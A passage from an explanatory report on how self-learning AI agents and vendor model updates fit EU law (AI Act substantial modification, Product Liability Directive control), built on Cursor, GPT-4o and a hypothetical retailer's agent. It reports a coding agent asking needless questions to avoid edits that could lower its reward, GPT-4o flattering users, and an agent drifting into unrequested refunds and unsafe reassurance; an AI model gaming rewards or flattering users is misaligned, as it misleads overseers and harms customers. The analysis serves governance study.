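- **Needless questions.** Part of the reward depended on the quality of the agent's edits, so code that it never wrote couldn't lower its score. Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the agent was editing less, and changed the reward.

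Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users notice when their work isn't done. As they note, this holds only if the reward reflects what users want. That condition can fail, as it did with GPT-4o, when people in the A/B test liked the faulty model. Cursor can see whether users keep the code, which is better evidence than a thumbs-up. But a programmer may keep insecure code for months without knowing it is insecure, and the agent would already have been rewarded for it.

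Cursor can release new versions of Composer so quickly that outside approval is almost impossible. OpenAI took about two days after completing its release to recognize the fault in GPT-4o. In that time, Cursor could release nine more versions, and over the retailer's twelve weeks it could release about 400. Cursor is also exploring versions tailored to particular organizations. It could then no longer undo a bad change by restoring one version for everybody, and a customer's own habits would have helped cause the change.

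### Which customers could avoid the change

OpenAI and Cursor each held the usage data, the earlier versions and the means of switching between them, so OpenAI could repair ChatGPT for some 500 million weekly users without their having to do anything. Users had supplied the ratings, but OpenAI wrote, without admitting legal liability, that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". This division of responsibility is sensible because no single user could see how the company combined millions of ratings or how much weight it gave them.

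A business whose staff used GPT-4o in ChatGPT could not approve the update or undo it. It could tell staff to use another model, or write custom instructions asking for less flattery. It also had little warning, as OpenAI's April 25 release note listed better timing in saving memories, stronger technical problem-solving and "subtle changes" to responses, but not the new use of ratings. The *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* have no entry for the update or its reversal, so it is unclear whether those customers received it.

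Enterprise administrators now have more control. For example, they can turn off access to GPT-6, and they had to enable GPT-6.1 Sol before their staff could use it. But these controls apply to separately named models. The April update kept the name GPT-4o, so such a control would have let administrators block GPT-4o entirely but not keep the earlier version.

Firms that used the model through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other companies' software call a model, could protect themselves by pinning a version, which means calling it by a fixed name. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a version named gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and a developer who called that version would have kept it through April. Others used the name chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI defined as the version of GPT-4o then in use in ChatGPT. It's unclear whether they received the faulty update. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o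 model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on April 25 that the update had not reached the API, while The Decoder wrote a day later that the "latest" name still pointed to ChatGPT's newest model. The API may have lagged behind ChatGPT. Either way, these developers had chosen a name that OpenAI could point to a different version at any time.

Developers who pinned a dated version of a model could miss improvements. In March 2025, OpenAI released an improved GPT-4o under the "latest" name and planned to offer a dated version within weeks. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, called the upgrade significant and complained that its release notes amounted to a single tweet. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *New Update to ( gpt-4o-2025-03-26 ) is not available on dashboard?* thought the dated version never appeared. If so, developers who wanted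 the March improvements had to accept the risk of an update like April's.

A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. In March 2026, OpenAI corrected the software that prepares images for GPT-5.4, and in September it fixed a similar fault affecting GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Customers got different results on some image tasks without choosing a new model. For the September fix, at least, OpenAI advised them to rerun their tests. Vendors also eventually retire old versions, on terms that depend on the contract.

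Cursor's two posts don't describe any way for a customer to stay on a particular version of Tab or Composer. A business that needs to approve changes in advance would have to ask Cursor for that option or use another model.

### The retailer's memory after a vendor rollback

Suppose the software firm had built the retailer's agent on the "latest" model name and the April update had reached it. For a few days, the agent would have reassured customers even more readily. Customers would have given those conversations high ratings, and the software would have saved them as examples to follow. After OpenAI restored the old model, the agent would still have drawn on the saved conversations. In Tallam's experiment, most of an agent's changed style lasted as long as its memories did, which suggests that some of the extra reassurance could have continued after the rollback.

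OpenAI could not have cleaned up those notes, because they belong to a system that another firm built and runs. ChatGPT has a similar problem with the memories it saves about its users. The April update changed when it saved them, but neither of OpenAI's accounts of the incident mentions checking the memories saved while the update was live.

The software firm could easily prepare for this by recording which model version was in use when the agent saved each note. After a vendor rollback, it could set aside all notes from the faulty period and test the agent without them. If the firm knows the model only by the name "latest", it would have to rely on the vendor's published dates, which may not match when its own agent changed.

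In the original story, only the memory changed, so a rollback by the model vendor would not undo the change. The software firm would have to roll back the agent's memory for that one retailer, as OpenAI rolled back ChatGPT. It would probably have less warning, because customers who receive refunds they never asked for have little reason to complain, whereas OpenAI received a wave of public complaints within days.

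## The EU AI Act and changes planned in advance

OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o rollback were voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes similar precautions compulsory for some AI systems. The vendor must test such a system before release, monitor it afterwards, and correct or withdraw it if it goes wrong. A system that keeps learning can change without a new assessment if the vendor described and assessed that kind of change before release. Such a *planned change* doesn't alter anyone's responsibilities, but an unplanned change can make the deployer responsible to regulators for the whole system.

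These rules cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing systems were late. For hiring tools and other uses that the Act lists by name, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

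### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

Under the Act, the *provider* of a system is the firm that develops it and markets it under its own name. The software firm is the provider of the customer-service agent. The company that trained the model has separate, lighter duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Otherwise, it is high-risk only if its purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. These uses include ranking job applicants and judging whether a person can repay a loan.

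The provider largely decides a system's purpose through its instructions, contracts and advertising. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule those uses out. Under the draft, adding a human reviewer isn't enough to avoid high-risk classification, although the Act exempts some systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

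Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and make it accurate and robust enough for its purpose. It must then complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider does this check itself. The deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and make sure any input data it controls suits the system's purpose.

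### When a change makes a system new

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification*. A change qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The system is already on the market or in use.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment.
3. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

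The law then treats the system as new. Article 43(4), which SpringLex reproduces, requires another conformity assessment even if only the current deployer will use the modified system. The firm may not have to redo every test, however. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, cites the EU's general guide to product rules, which does not require a firm to repeat tests on anything the modification did not affect.

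The third condition is the hardest to apply. Almost any change to a model affects its accuracy a little, and the definition sets no minimum effect. It also doesn't require compliance to get worse. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, broadens the test further by referring to changes that "may affect" compliance.

Under Article 43(4), when a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that documentation to describe in detail the changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant, so a statement that the system "may improve over time" is unlikely to be enough.

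For example, the provider of a hiring tool might document that it will retrain the tool every month on new applications of the same kind, that accuracy must stay above 85%, and that the shortlisting rates of men and women may differ by at most three percentage points. Retraining within those limits is a planned change. If the gap reaches six points, the change falls outside the plan, even if the provider followed the retraining procedure. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews comparable plans for medical software before release, whereas the hiring tool's provider would approve its own plan.

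Article 25 determines who has to deal with a substantial modification. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer or another firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

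The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider, and the 2026 amendment requires it to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This help is essential to a retailer that has become responsible for software it can't inspect. But the original provider doesn't have to give it if it clearly stated that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

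### Duties that continue after release

Several duties apply while a high-risk system is in use, whether or not anyone has substantially modified it. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life, including its interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

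Article 15(4) applies to systems that keep learning. Their provider must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations, which the Act calls a *feedback loop*. The retailer's agent was in a similar loop, since its ratings shaped its next replies. If "biased" refers only to discrimination, the article wouldn't cover the agent's habit of giving refunds.

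The provider's and deployer's monitoring duties depend on each other. A deployer that follows the instructions will look for the problems the provider mentions, and the provider learns about many failures only if deployers report them. If the instructions for a hiring tool don't include comparing shortlisting rates across groups, both firms could miss a growing gap while each believes it is doing its job.

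The AI Act contains little about rollback. Article 15(4) mentions backup plans as one possible way to make a system robust. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but a log of events isn't a copy of the agent's memory. A provider that kept no copies could meet its duty under Article 20 by switching the system off. This would protect the public, but the deployer would lose a tool that had worked well a few months earlier. The dated snapshots that Nannini and colleagues recommend would let the provider repair the system instead.

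### Five changes to a hiring tool

The CERRE paper's main example also involves a retailer, but the system screens job applications. The vendor assessed it for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The paper first describes a large change, which is likely to be a substantial modification if the assessment didn't anticipate it. It then describes four smaller changes whose status is less certain. For these four, the results below are the most natural reading of the Act.

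| Change | Who makes it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool also assesses staff for promotion, using performance reviews, attendance records and a new video-analysis feature | Retailer | Substantial modification; the retailer becomes the provider |
| The tool ranks outside candidates for every job the company advertises | Retailer | Unclear; perhaps a breach of the instructions |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications | Retailer | Exempt if the vendor planned it and the results stay within the limits |
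| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Retailer, using settings from the vendor | Depends on which settings the vendor assessed |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Vendor | Substantial modification if unplanned and compliance is affected; the vendor remains the provider |

The Act lists promotion as a separate use from recruitment, and the vendor never tested the risks that the new data and video feature bring. Few people would object to treating the retailer as the provider. The video feature might be illegal, since the Act bans most systems that infer emotions in the workplace.

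The text doesn't fully address using the tool for every advertised job. A tool that the vendor tested on shop assistants may be poor at judging accountants, so its purpose has arguably changed. But Article 3(23) requires "a change to an AI system", and the retailer hasn't changed the software. The separate rule on changed purposes doesn't apply either, because it covers only systems that weren't high-risk before. The retailer has probably broken its duty to follow the instructions, but that is less serious than becoming the provider.

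Even retraining that looks routine can shift the tool's performance across demographic groups. The tool may also learn from applications it has already filtered, the kind of feedback loop that Article 15(4) targets. A plan that only permits retraining on "similar data" would do little about this, so it would also need to set limits on the results.

The effects of changing a setting can be hard to predict. Lowering a cut-off, for example, lets more people through but can make the outcome less equal. Suppose that 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women score above the original cut-off, so the women's rate is 80% of the men's. If 50 men and 35 women get through with a lower cut-off, the ratio falls to 70%, even though no code or training data has changed. Since the vendor supplied the control, it should have tested the range it offered, and it would be odd to treat the retailer as having modified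 the system by moving a slider within that range.

If the vendor replaces the general-purpose model, the retailer remains the deployer because the vendor made the change. Relying on a "latest" model name complicates this, because another company can then change the system while the vendor remains its provider. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. A vendor of hiring tools would be wise to include advance notice of new versions in that agreement, or to pin the version it assessed.

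### Four connected systems in a hospital

A plan made for one system may not account for others that use its output. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that runs four high-risk systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications from surgery. The second advises on anesthetic doses, and recommends more cautious doses when the first has rated the patient high-risk. The third monitors patients on the ward for deterioration and sets off alarms sooner for high-risk patients. The fourth helps allocate beds and decide on discharges, partly based on the ward system's estimates.

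The vendor of the risk-scoring system then recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The update follows a plan that the vendor declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. The other vendors have not changed their systems, but they tested them with the old scores, and the new scores mean something different.

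Suppose the ward system treats any patient who scores above 20% as high-risk. The old scoring system gave an 80-year-old patient 22%, and the new one gives her a more accurate 17%. The new score makes her less safe, because the ward system's designers chose its thresholds to suit the old scores, and her readings would now have to be worse to trigger an alarm.

No vendor has an obvious reason to start a new assessment. The hospital might be responsible, since it connected the systems and is the only party sure to know they are connected. The European Commission's draft lends this some support, because it treats several AI systems that jointly influence a decision about a person as a single system. However, that passage concerns whether Annex III systems are high-risk, and these systems are medical devices, which are high-risk by the other route. The passage also doesn't specify who must reassess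 the combination when one part changes.

The duty in Article 72 to monitor interactions between AI systems is a more practical basis for catching the problem. To fulfill it, the scoring vendor would need to know who uses its scores, and the ward vendor would need to hear about the update. According to CERRE, the Act contains little about such notifications. The hospital could protect itself by requiring notice of every recalibration and testing the whole chain on old patient records before accepting the change.

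### When nobody made the change

In the hiring and hospital cases, a firm decided to make a change. An agent that learns from its own work can depart from its assessed behavior without anyone deciding to change it. Article 25 makes a deployer the provider only if the deployer makes a substantial modification, but Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification by its effects, without specifying who must cause it. Changes that result from the agent's own learning could therefore count as a substantial modification even though nobody made them.

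If an automatic change is a substantial modification, the most convincing reading is that the original provider is responsible for the new assessment required by Article 43(4), because no other firm has taken over its role. The learning exemption in Recital 128 supports this reading. It says that automatic changes to how a system carries out its functions are not substantial modifications if the provider planned them. The exemption would be unnecessary if automatic changes could never be substantial modifications.

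When an agent writes notes in order to reuse them, the provider has a weak case for arguing that its code and model are unchanged and that the notes are only input data, supplied in effect by the deployer's customers. The Act's definition of an AI system expressly allows for adaptiveness after deployment, and Chen and colleagues also count such notes as part of the agent. The provider's case is stronger when the deployer shaped the learning. The deployer has made the modification if the provider shipped the agent with its memory switched off and the deployer switched it on against the instructions, but not if the deployer merely used the memory as the provider intended.

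Even if the provider is responsible, a new conformity assessment is an awkward remedy. The rule depends on a firm being able to assess a change before introducing it. A change that an agent learns on its own is already in use by the time anyone finds it, and it may have no clear starting date. The duties to monitor and correct are therefore more useful than the duty to reassess, because they apply even when nobody decided to make a change.

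The Commission has yet to settle these points. *Article 96*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, obliges it to issue guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities under Article 25. The Commission notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both as in preparation, and the draft of May 2026 confirms that the Article 25 guidelines were still unfinished. Neither set seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The consultation on the classification draft closed on July 23.

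### General-purpose agents that drift into high-risk work

Many agents aren't high-risk when their vendors release them, so they never go through a conformity assessment. Without one, there is no record of an assessed purpose, a baseline level of performance or limits on learning to compare a change against, and no way to tell whether the change was "foreseen" under the modification rules. Such an agent can change a great deal without the high-risk rules applying, until its purpose becomes high-risk.

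Sometimes the change of purpose is clear. In another CERRE example, a company uses a general chat system to build a tool that sorts job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it hasn't altered the chat system. But the company might instead give all its employees the same chat system as an office assistant. HR staff might use it to summarize CVs, then to compare candidates' skills and experience, while still ranking the candidates themselves. At a university, teachers might use the assistant to write sample answers, then grade students' work against them by hand. In both cases, it isn't clear when support for a human decision becomes a high-risk use. A low threshold would turn thousands of ordinary employers into AI providers.

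An agent can move into a high-risk use without any human choosing the new task. Suppose the retailer's agent can offer payment by installments. Customers like installments and leave high ratings, and the agent starts judging from their messages who is likely to pay. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. But under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intended, which the agent can't change. Under the European Commission's draft, a system whose intended purpose includes no listed use can't be high-risk under Annex III.

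Taken literally, this would leave the retailer with an unregulated credit assessor because nobody intended the agent to assess credit. Regulators are unlikely to be happy with that result, and they have some ways around it. If the software firm advertised its agent for every kind of business decision, high-risk uses would count as part of its purpose from the start under the draft, and the software firm would be responsible. If the retailer discovers what the agent is doing and lets it continue, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the retailer has adopted the new purpose. Neither argument helps when a vendor sold the agent for a narrow task and the deployer hasn't noticed the drift. The CERRE paper finds Article 25 ill-suited to such agents and recommends that the Commission clarify how the vendor and the firm running the agent should share responsibility.

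Once a firm becomes the provider, it has to assess an agent that has already learned. It would need to choose between assessing the agent with its current memory and clearing the memory to start from a version it can describe. Clearing the memory is safer but may remove what made the agent useful to the firm.

### Small changes that add up

Agents that do have a baseline can move away from it gradually. CERRE suggests periodically reviewing whether small updates, none substantial alone, add up to a substantial modification. The paper proposes this review as a safeguard if routine updates are treated permissively, and notes that regulators would have to weigh it against the cost to firms.

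Suppose a hiring tool's plan allows each update to lower accuracy for older applicants by at most one percentage point. Twelve monthly updates that each lowered it by half a point would all pass, but together they would lower it by six points. To catch this, the reviewer has to compare the current version with the original, not just with the previous version. The wording of Article 3(23) supports this approach because it measures changes against the *initial* conformity assessment.

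The interval between reviews matters too. A hiring vendor that retrained as often as Cursor would release hundreds of versions between quarterly reviews. An agent that learns from its own notes may have no updates to count, so it would make more sense to schedule its reviews by the number of tasks completed, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their tests. Even then, an abrupt change could cause damage between reviews. A general-purpose agent would also first need a baseline, which a deployer could create by saving a copy of the agent and a set of test results on the day it accepts the agent for use.

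### Retraining a general-purpose model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and a separate test for firms that modify them. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a firm that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original amount, it uses a substitute threshold. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives this threshold as one-third of 10²⁵ operations for the most capable models and one-third of 10²³ for others.

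An invented example shows how high this threshold is. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the software firm retrains the model on a million customer conversations of 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold. Slaughter and May report that the Commission expects few firms to reach the threshold for now.

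A firm that does reach it takes on duties only for its modification, such as documenting what it changed. The Act also exempts some firms that use a modified model only within their own business. CERRE warns that firms can't rely on this exemption if the work is essential to a service for others, affects people's rights, or involves a model in the most dangerous class.

The rule is predictable because compute is easy to measure, but compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. The kind of training that made a model hostile in the experiment by Betley and colleagues uses a tiny fraction of the original compute. Notes in an agent's memory use no training compute at all. A firm that stays below the threshold could still have substantially modified a high-risk system built on the model, because that test depends on the system's compliance and purpose rather than on compute.

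### Incentives in the rules

A provider that plans for many kinds of change will face fewer new assessments, so it has a reason to declare the widest limits it can defend. For most Annex III systems, the provider also assesses its own plan, and a regulator may not look at it until something goes wrong. The main restraint is that the provider must be able to show that the system complies throughout the declared range. A provider that permits a ten-point gender gap in the shortlist, for example, has to explain why a tool with that gap is acceptable. For the rule to work well, regulators need to ask for that explanation rather than accept a long list of permitted changes with no limits on results.

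The rule may also discourage providers from improving a mediocre system. An unplanned update that makes a hiring tool fairer may "affect" its compliance, and the provider would then have to assess it again. CERRE argues for keeping routine updates outside the rule so that firms don't put off improvements. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported the paper's series, and firms like these would benefit from a lenient reading, though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its content. The concern about delayed improvements is still sensible, especially for systems that already comply, since Article 20 requires providers to fix those that don't.

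Deployers have a similar reason not to modify a system. A retailer that adds its own safety filter to a hiring tool might become the tool's provider, while one that leaves a known weakness in place and reports it stays a deployer. Vendors benefit from forbidding high-risk uses in their terms, because this can free them from the duty to help a customer that ignores the ban. Under the European Commission's draft, a vendor could not rely on such a ban while its advertising promotes the forbidden uses. But a vendor whose advertising is consistent with its ban could still leave the customer to assess a system the customer knows little about.

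The exemption for older systems could matter most. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to systems already in use before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The original cut-off was August 2, 2026, when the rules for listed uses were then due to start. If the cut-off moves with the start date, vendors will have another 16 months to release exempt systems.

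This favors agents that learn. An old hiring tool comes under the Act if its vendor redesigns it, but an agent whose memory grows for years may keep the same design throughout and so stay outside it. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a substantial modification, but that test depends on whether the provider foresaw the change in the first conformity assessment, which an old system never had. A vendor could release a self-learning agent shortly before the cut-off and argue that everything it learned afterwards was part of the original design. If that argument succeeded, the vendor would have no duty under the high-risk rules to monitor what the agent learned.

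### Whether the retailer's agent is high-risk

The customer-service agent probably falls outside these rules. Annex III doesn't list answering customers' questions or refunding a kettle. Its entries on essential services cover public benefits, credit, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. The agent also doesn't seem to be a safety component. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 limits that term to systems that their provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and excludes those meant solely for user assistance or service efficiency. The agent did give a customer dangerous advice about an overheating appliance, but the software firm sold it to handle customer service.

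Small differences could make the agent high-risk. If it took phone calls and inferred customers' anger from their voices, it would be an emotion recognition system, which is high-risk. The European Commission's draft doesn't treat inferring emotions from typed text the same way, because text isn't biometric data. Under the draft, the agent could also be high-risk if the software firm advertised it as a tool for "any decision in your business", even in a shop that uses it only for refunds.

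If the agent is not high-risk, the Act doesn't require either firm to monitor its memory, limit its learning or keep an earlier version to restore. Customers must still be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI, and both firms must help their staff learn about AI. The agent's notes don't affect the model vendor's separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

If the agent were high-risk, the software firm would bear most of the responsibility, because it designed the learning and would have had to address the feedback loop before release. Stating in the documentation that the agent saves notes and ratings would not alone make the later behavior a planned change, because Article 43(4) also covers changes in performance. The firm would also have needed limits, such as a maximum share of refunds that no customer requested, and a way to enforce them. The retailer would have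 had to monitor the agent as instructed. Once it had reason to believe that the agent was reassuring people about overheating appliances, the retailer would have had to suspend the agent and report the danger.

Even then, the duty to suspend a system would not cover the retailer's €400,000 loss, because that duty concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider might still have to act on the refunds if they showed that the agent was no longer accurate enough for its purpose. But the Act has no mechanism for reimbursing the retailer or compensating the burned customer.

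## The EU Product Liability Directive and the test of control

The burned customer has better prospects under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive. Makers of products such as kettles and cars already faced strict liability under a 1985 directive. The new directive expressly extends that liability to software and includes rules for products that change after sale.

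A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software that it still controls. The definition of control therefore matters a great deal for an agent that learns, and it is hard to apply when one firm can update the agent and another holds its memory.

### Which agents the directive covers

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the customer's own device or over the internet as a service. The retailer's agent is therefore a product, and the software firm is its manufacturer. The directive exempts free open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. A firm that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so the retailer would be the manufacturer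 if it had built its own agent with OpenClaw.

The directive applies to products that reach the market, or first go into use, after December 8, 2026. The original text had "after December 9", but the old directive covers only products from before December 9, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

Learning might bring an older agent under the new rules. As under the AI Act, a product counts as new after a substantial modification, and the directive's preamble includes modifications that result from an AI system's continuous learning. The modified product counts as reaching the market when the modification happens, so an agent sold in November 2026 could become a new product in March 2027. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an old system can stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design remains the same.

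The directive uses the threshold for substantial modification in product safety law, such as the AI Act's, where there is one. Otherwise, a change must meet two conditions:

1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

If this general test applies to the retailer's agent, the habit of giving refunds doesn't meet it, because unwanted refunds aren't a safety hazard. The habit of reassuring people about overheating appliances probably does, unless the software firm foresaw it. But a firm that foresaw it would have to explain why it sold the agent anyway. The date of the modification would also be hard to establish, since the habit grew over several weeks. That date can matter for old agents, and the ten-year period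 after which injured people lose their claims also restarts from it.

### When a learning agent is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability of the product to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm caused by that behavior.

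Matthias excused the elevator's manufacturer because it couldn't have predicted what the machine would learn. Under the directive, selling an elevator that can behave unpredictably is a reason to hold the manufacturer liable if someone gets hurt. A warning in the manual wouldn't be enough to avoid liability, because listing everything that might go wrong doesn't make a defective product safe.

The preamble doesn't make every unexpected behavior a defect, though. A product's ability to learn is only one of the circumstances in Article 7, and the injured person still has to show that the product was less safe than the public could expect. It would be hard, for example, to call an agent unsafe because it learned to give long-winded answers.

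Control also determines the date as of which a court judges a product's safety. This is normally the release date, but if the manufacturer keeps control after release, it is the date that control ends. Suppose the software firm releases its agent in January 2027 and supports it until the end of 2029. The firm can't rely on what people expected of such agents in January 2027 if expectations have since risen. A better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. Courts must also consider recalls and other safety measures, but these don't create a presumption of a defect. A vendor can therefore roll back a bad update without conceding a claim, although a public explanation like OpenAI's would help a claimant's lawyer.

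### The definition of control

Article 4(5) describes two forms of *manufacturer's control*. In the first, the manufacturer adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or authorizes or consents to someone else doing so. The second requires only that the manufacturer be able to supply software updates or upgrades, directly or through another firm.

A manufacturer doesn't consent to a third party's component merely by making the connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. If the retailer connects the agent to a supplier's product manuals, the software firm doesn't control those manuals just because its agent can read them. But the firm can be liable for a component it presents as part of its product. The preamble gives the example of a smart television advertised with a video app that the buyer must download from another company's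 website. The television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the app, alongside the app's maker.

Under the directive's definition, a manufacturer that can send updates to a product has control over it, even if it never sends one. The manufacturer doesn't have to monitor the product or know what the product has learned. The directive imposes no duty to provide updates, but a firm that can send them may be liable if the product becomes unsafe without them.

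Article 11 contains the defense that a defect arose after release, and takes it away where the defect is due to any of these things within the manufacturer's control:

- software, including updates and upgrades
- a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions
- a lack of updates necessary to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification

The preamble specifically mentions machine-learning algorithms as a source of later defects for which a manufacturer remains liable.

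### When the deployer holds the memory

A vendor that hosts the retailer's agent can change the code and read and delete the notes, so there is little doubt that it has control. But some businesses run agents on their own servers to protect customer data. The vendor can then send updates without seeing the notes.

| Arrangement | Who holds the memory | Does the software firm have control? |
|---|---|---|
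| The software firm hosts the agent | Software firm | Yes |
| The retailer hosts the agent and the software firm supplies updates | Retailer | Yes, on the wording of the definition |
| The retailer hosts the agent and the software firm can no longer supply updates | Retailer | Probably not, unless the firm authorized or consented to the later change |

In the middle arrangement, the software firm could argue that its code never changed and that the harm came from notes on someone else's computer. Article 11 removes the defense only if the defect is due to something within the firm's control, such as software, and a note about a refund isn't software. The preamble also excludes information, such as media files and e-books, from the meaning of "product".

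The injured customer has two good answers. She can argue that the agent was defective from the first day, because it was designed to treat high ratings as a guide to future conduct, with no safeguard for safety questions. If so, the defense fails whether or not the firm kept control. She can also argue that the defect lies in the software that selects old notes and adds them to the prompt, and that the firm could have updated this software. For example, without reading any of the notes, the firm could have made every retailer's agent ignore them whenever a customer mentioned heat, smoke or burning.

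Her arguments seem stronger, although no court has applied the new directive yet. The result is also reasonable for design, but less satisfactory for detection, because only the retailer could have found the bad notes and the directive doesn't require it to look for them. A software firm that expects to be liable should ask for access to the memory, or design the agent so that its memory can't affect safety advice.

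The firm could try to end its control over the agent by giving up its ability to send updates. It would still be liable for the original design, and the retailer would have an agent that nobody could repair.

The retailer might refuse an update, perhaps because it has pinned a version that it trusts. Under the preamble, a manufacturer is not liable for a missing security update if the product's owner failed to install it. The software firm would have a good argument that other safety updates should be treated the same way. But if the agent was already defective when the firm released it, this argument wouldn't help, and the retailer's refusal would not reduce what the firm owes the customer.

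### The customer's claim against the software firm

The directive covers personal injuries such as burns. The customer could recover her medical costs and lost income, plus compensation for pain if national law allows it. She could also claim for damage to her home. She doesn't have to prove that the software firm was careless, but she must prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

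The software firm's most interesting objection is that the agent only gave her information and didn't heat the appliance itself, and the directive doesn't treat the content of an e-book as a product. But an e-book's content is fixed, while the agent produced its reply by running software, and the preamble recognizes that software can cause damage through its execution. A court could still decide that harm from bad advice falls outside the directive, which would greatly reduce the directive's value for people who rely on chat agents.

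The customer also needs evidence, but she has only her own messages and the burn, while the firms have the rest. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. She could ask for the log of her conversation and all saved copies of the agent's memory. If the defendant fails to disclose them, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

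Even with the records, she may be unable to show how thousands of notes affected one reply. Under Article 10(4), if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the firm may try to disprove it. According to the preamble, she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why this makes her case hard to prove.

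Rerunning the customer's question with the agent's memory from week one could show whether the agent was already defective at release or became defective through learning, a distinction the experiments on learning agents were designed to make. A software firm that hosts the agent is liable for both kinds of defect, so the customer can win her case without proving which kind it was.

The disclosure rule is weak because it covers only evidence the defendant has. A firm that never saved the agent's week-one memory can't disclose it, and the missing record doesn't automatically trigger the presumption of defect. Saving little could still hurt a vendor, because it would have less evidence to disprove a presumed defect. If it no longer controlled the agent, it would also struggle to prove that the defect arose after release.

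If the retailer holds the agent's memory and the customer sues only the software firm, a third party has the important evidence. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

The software firm may also plead that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the *development risk defense*. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the firm's own ignorance isn't enough. In 2025, *Your Agent May Misevolve* described agents that learned harmful habits from good ratings, so a vendor selling a similar design in 2027 would find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

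### The model vendor and the retailer

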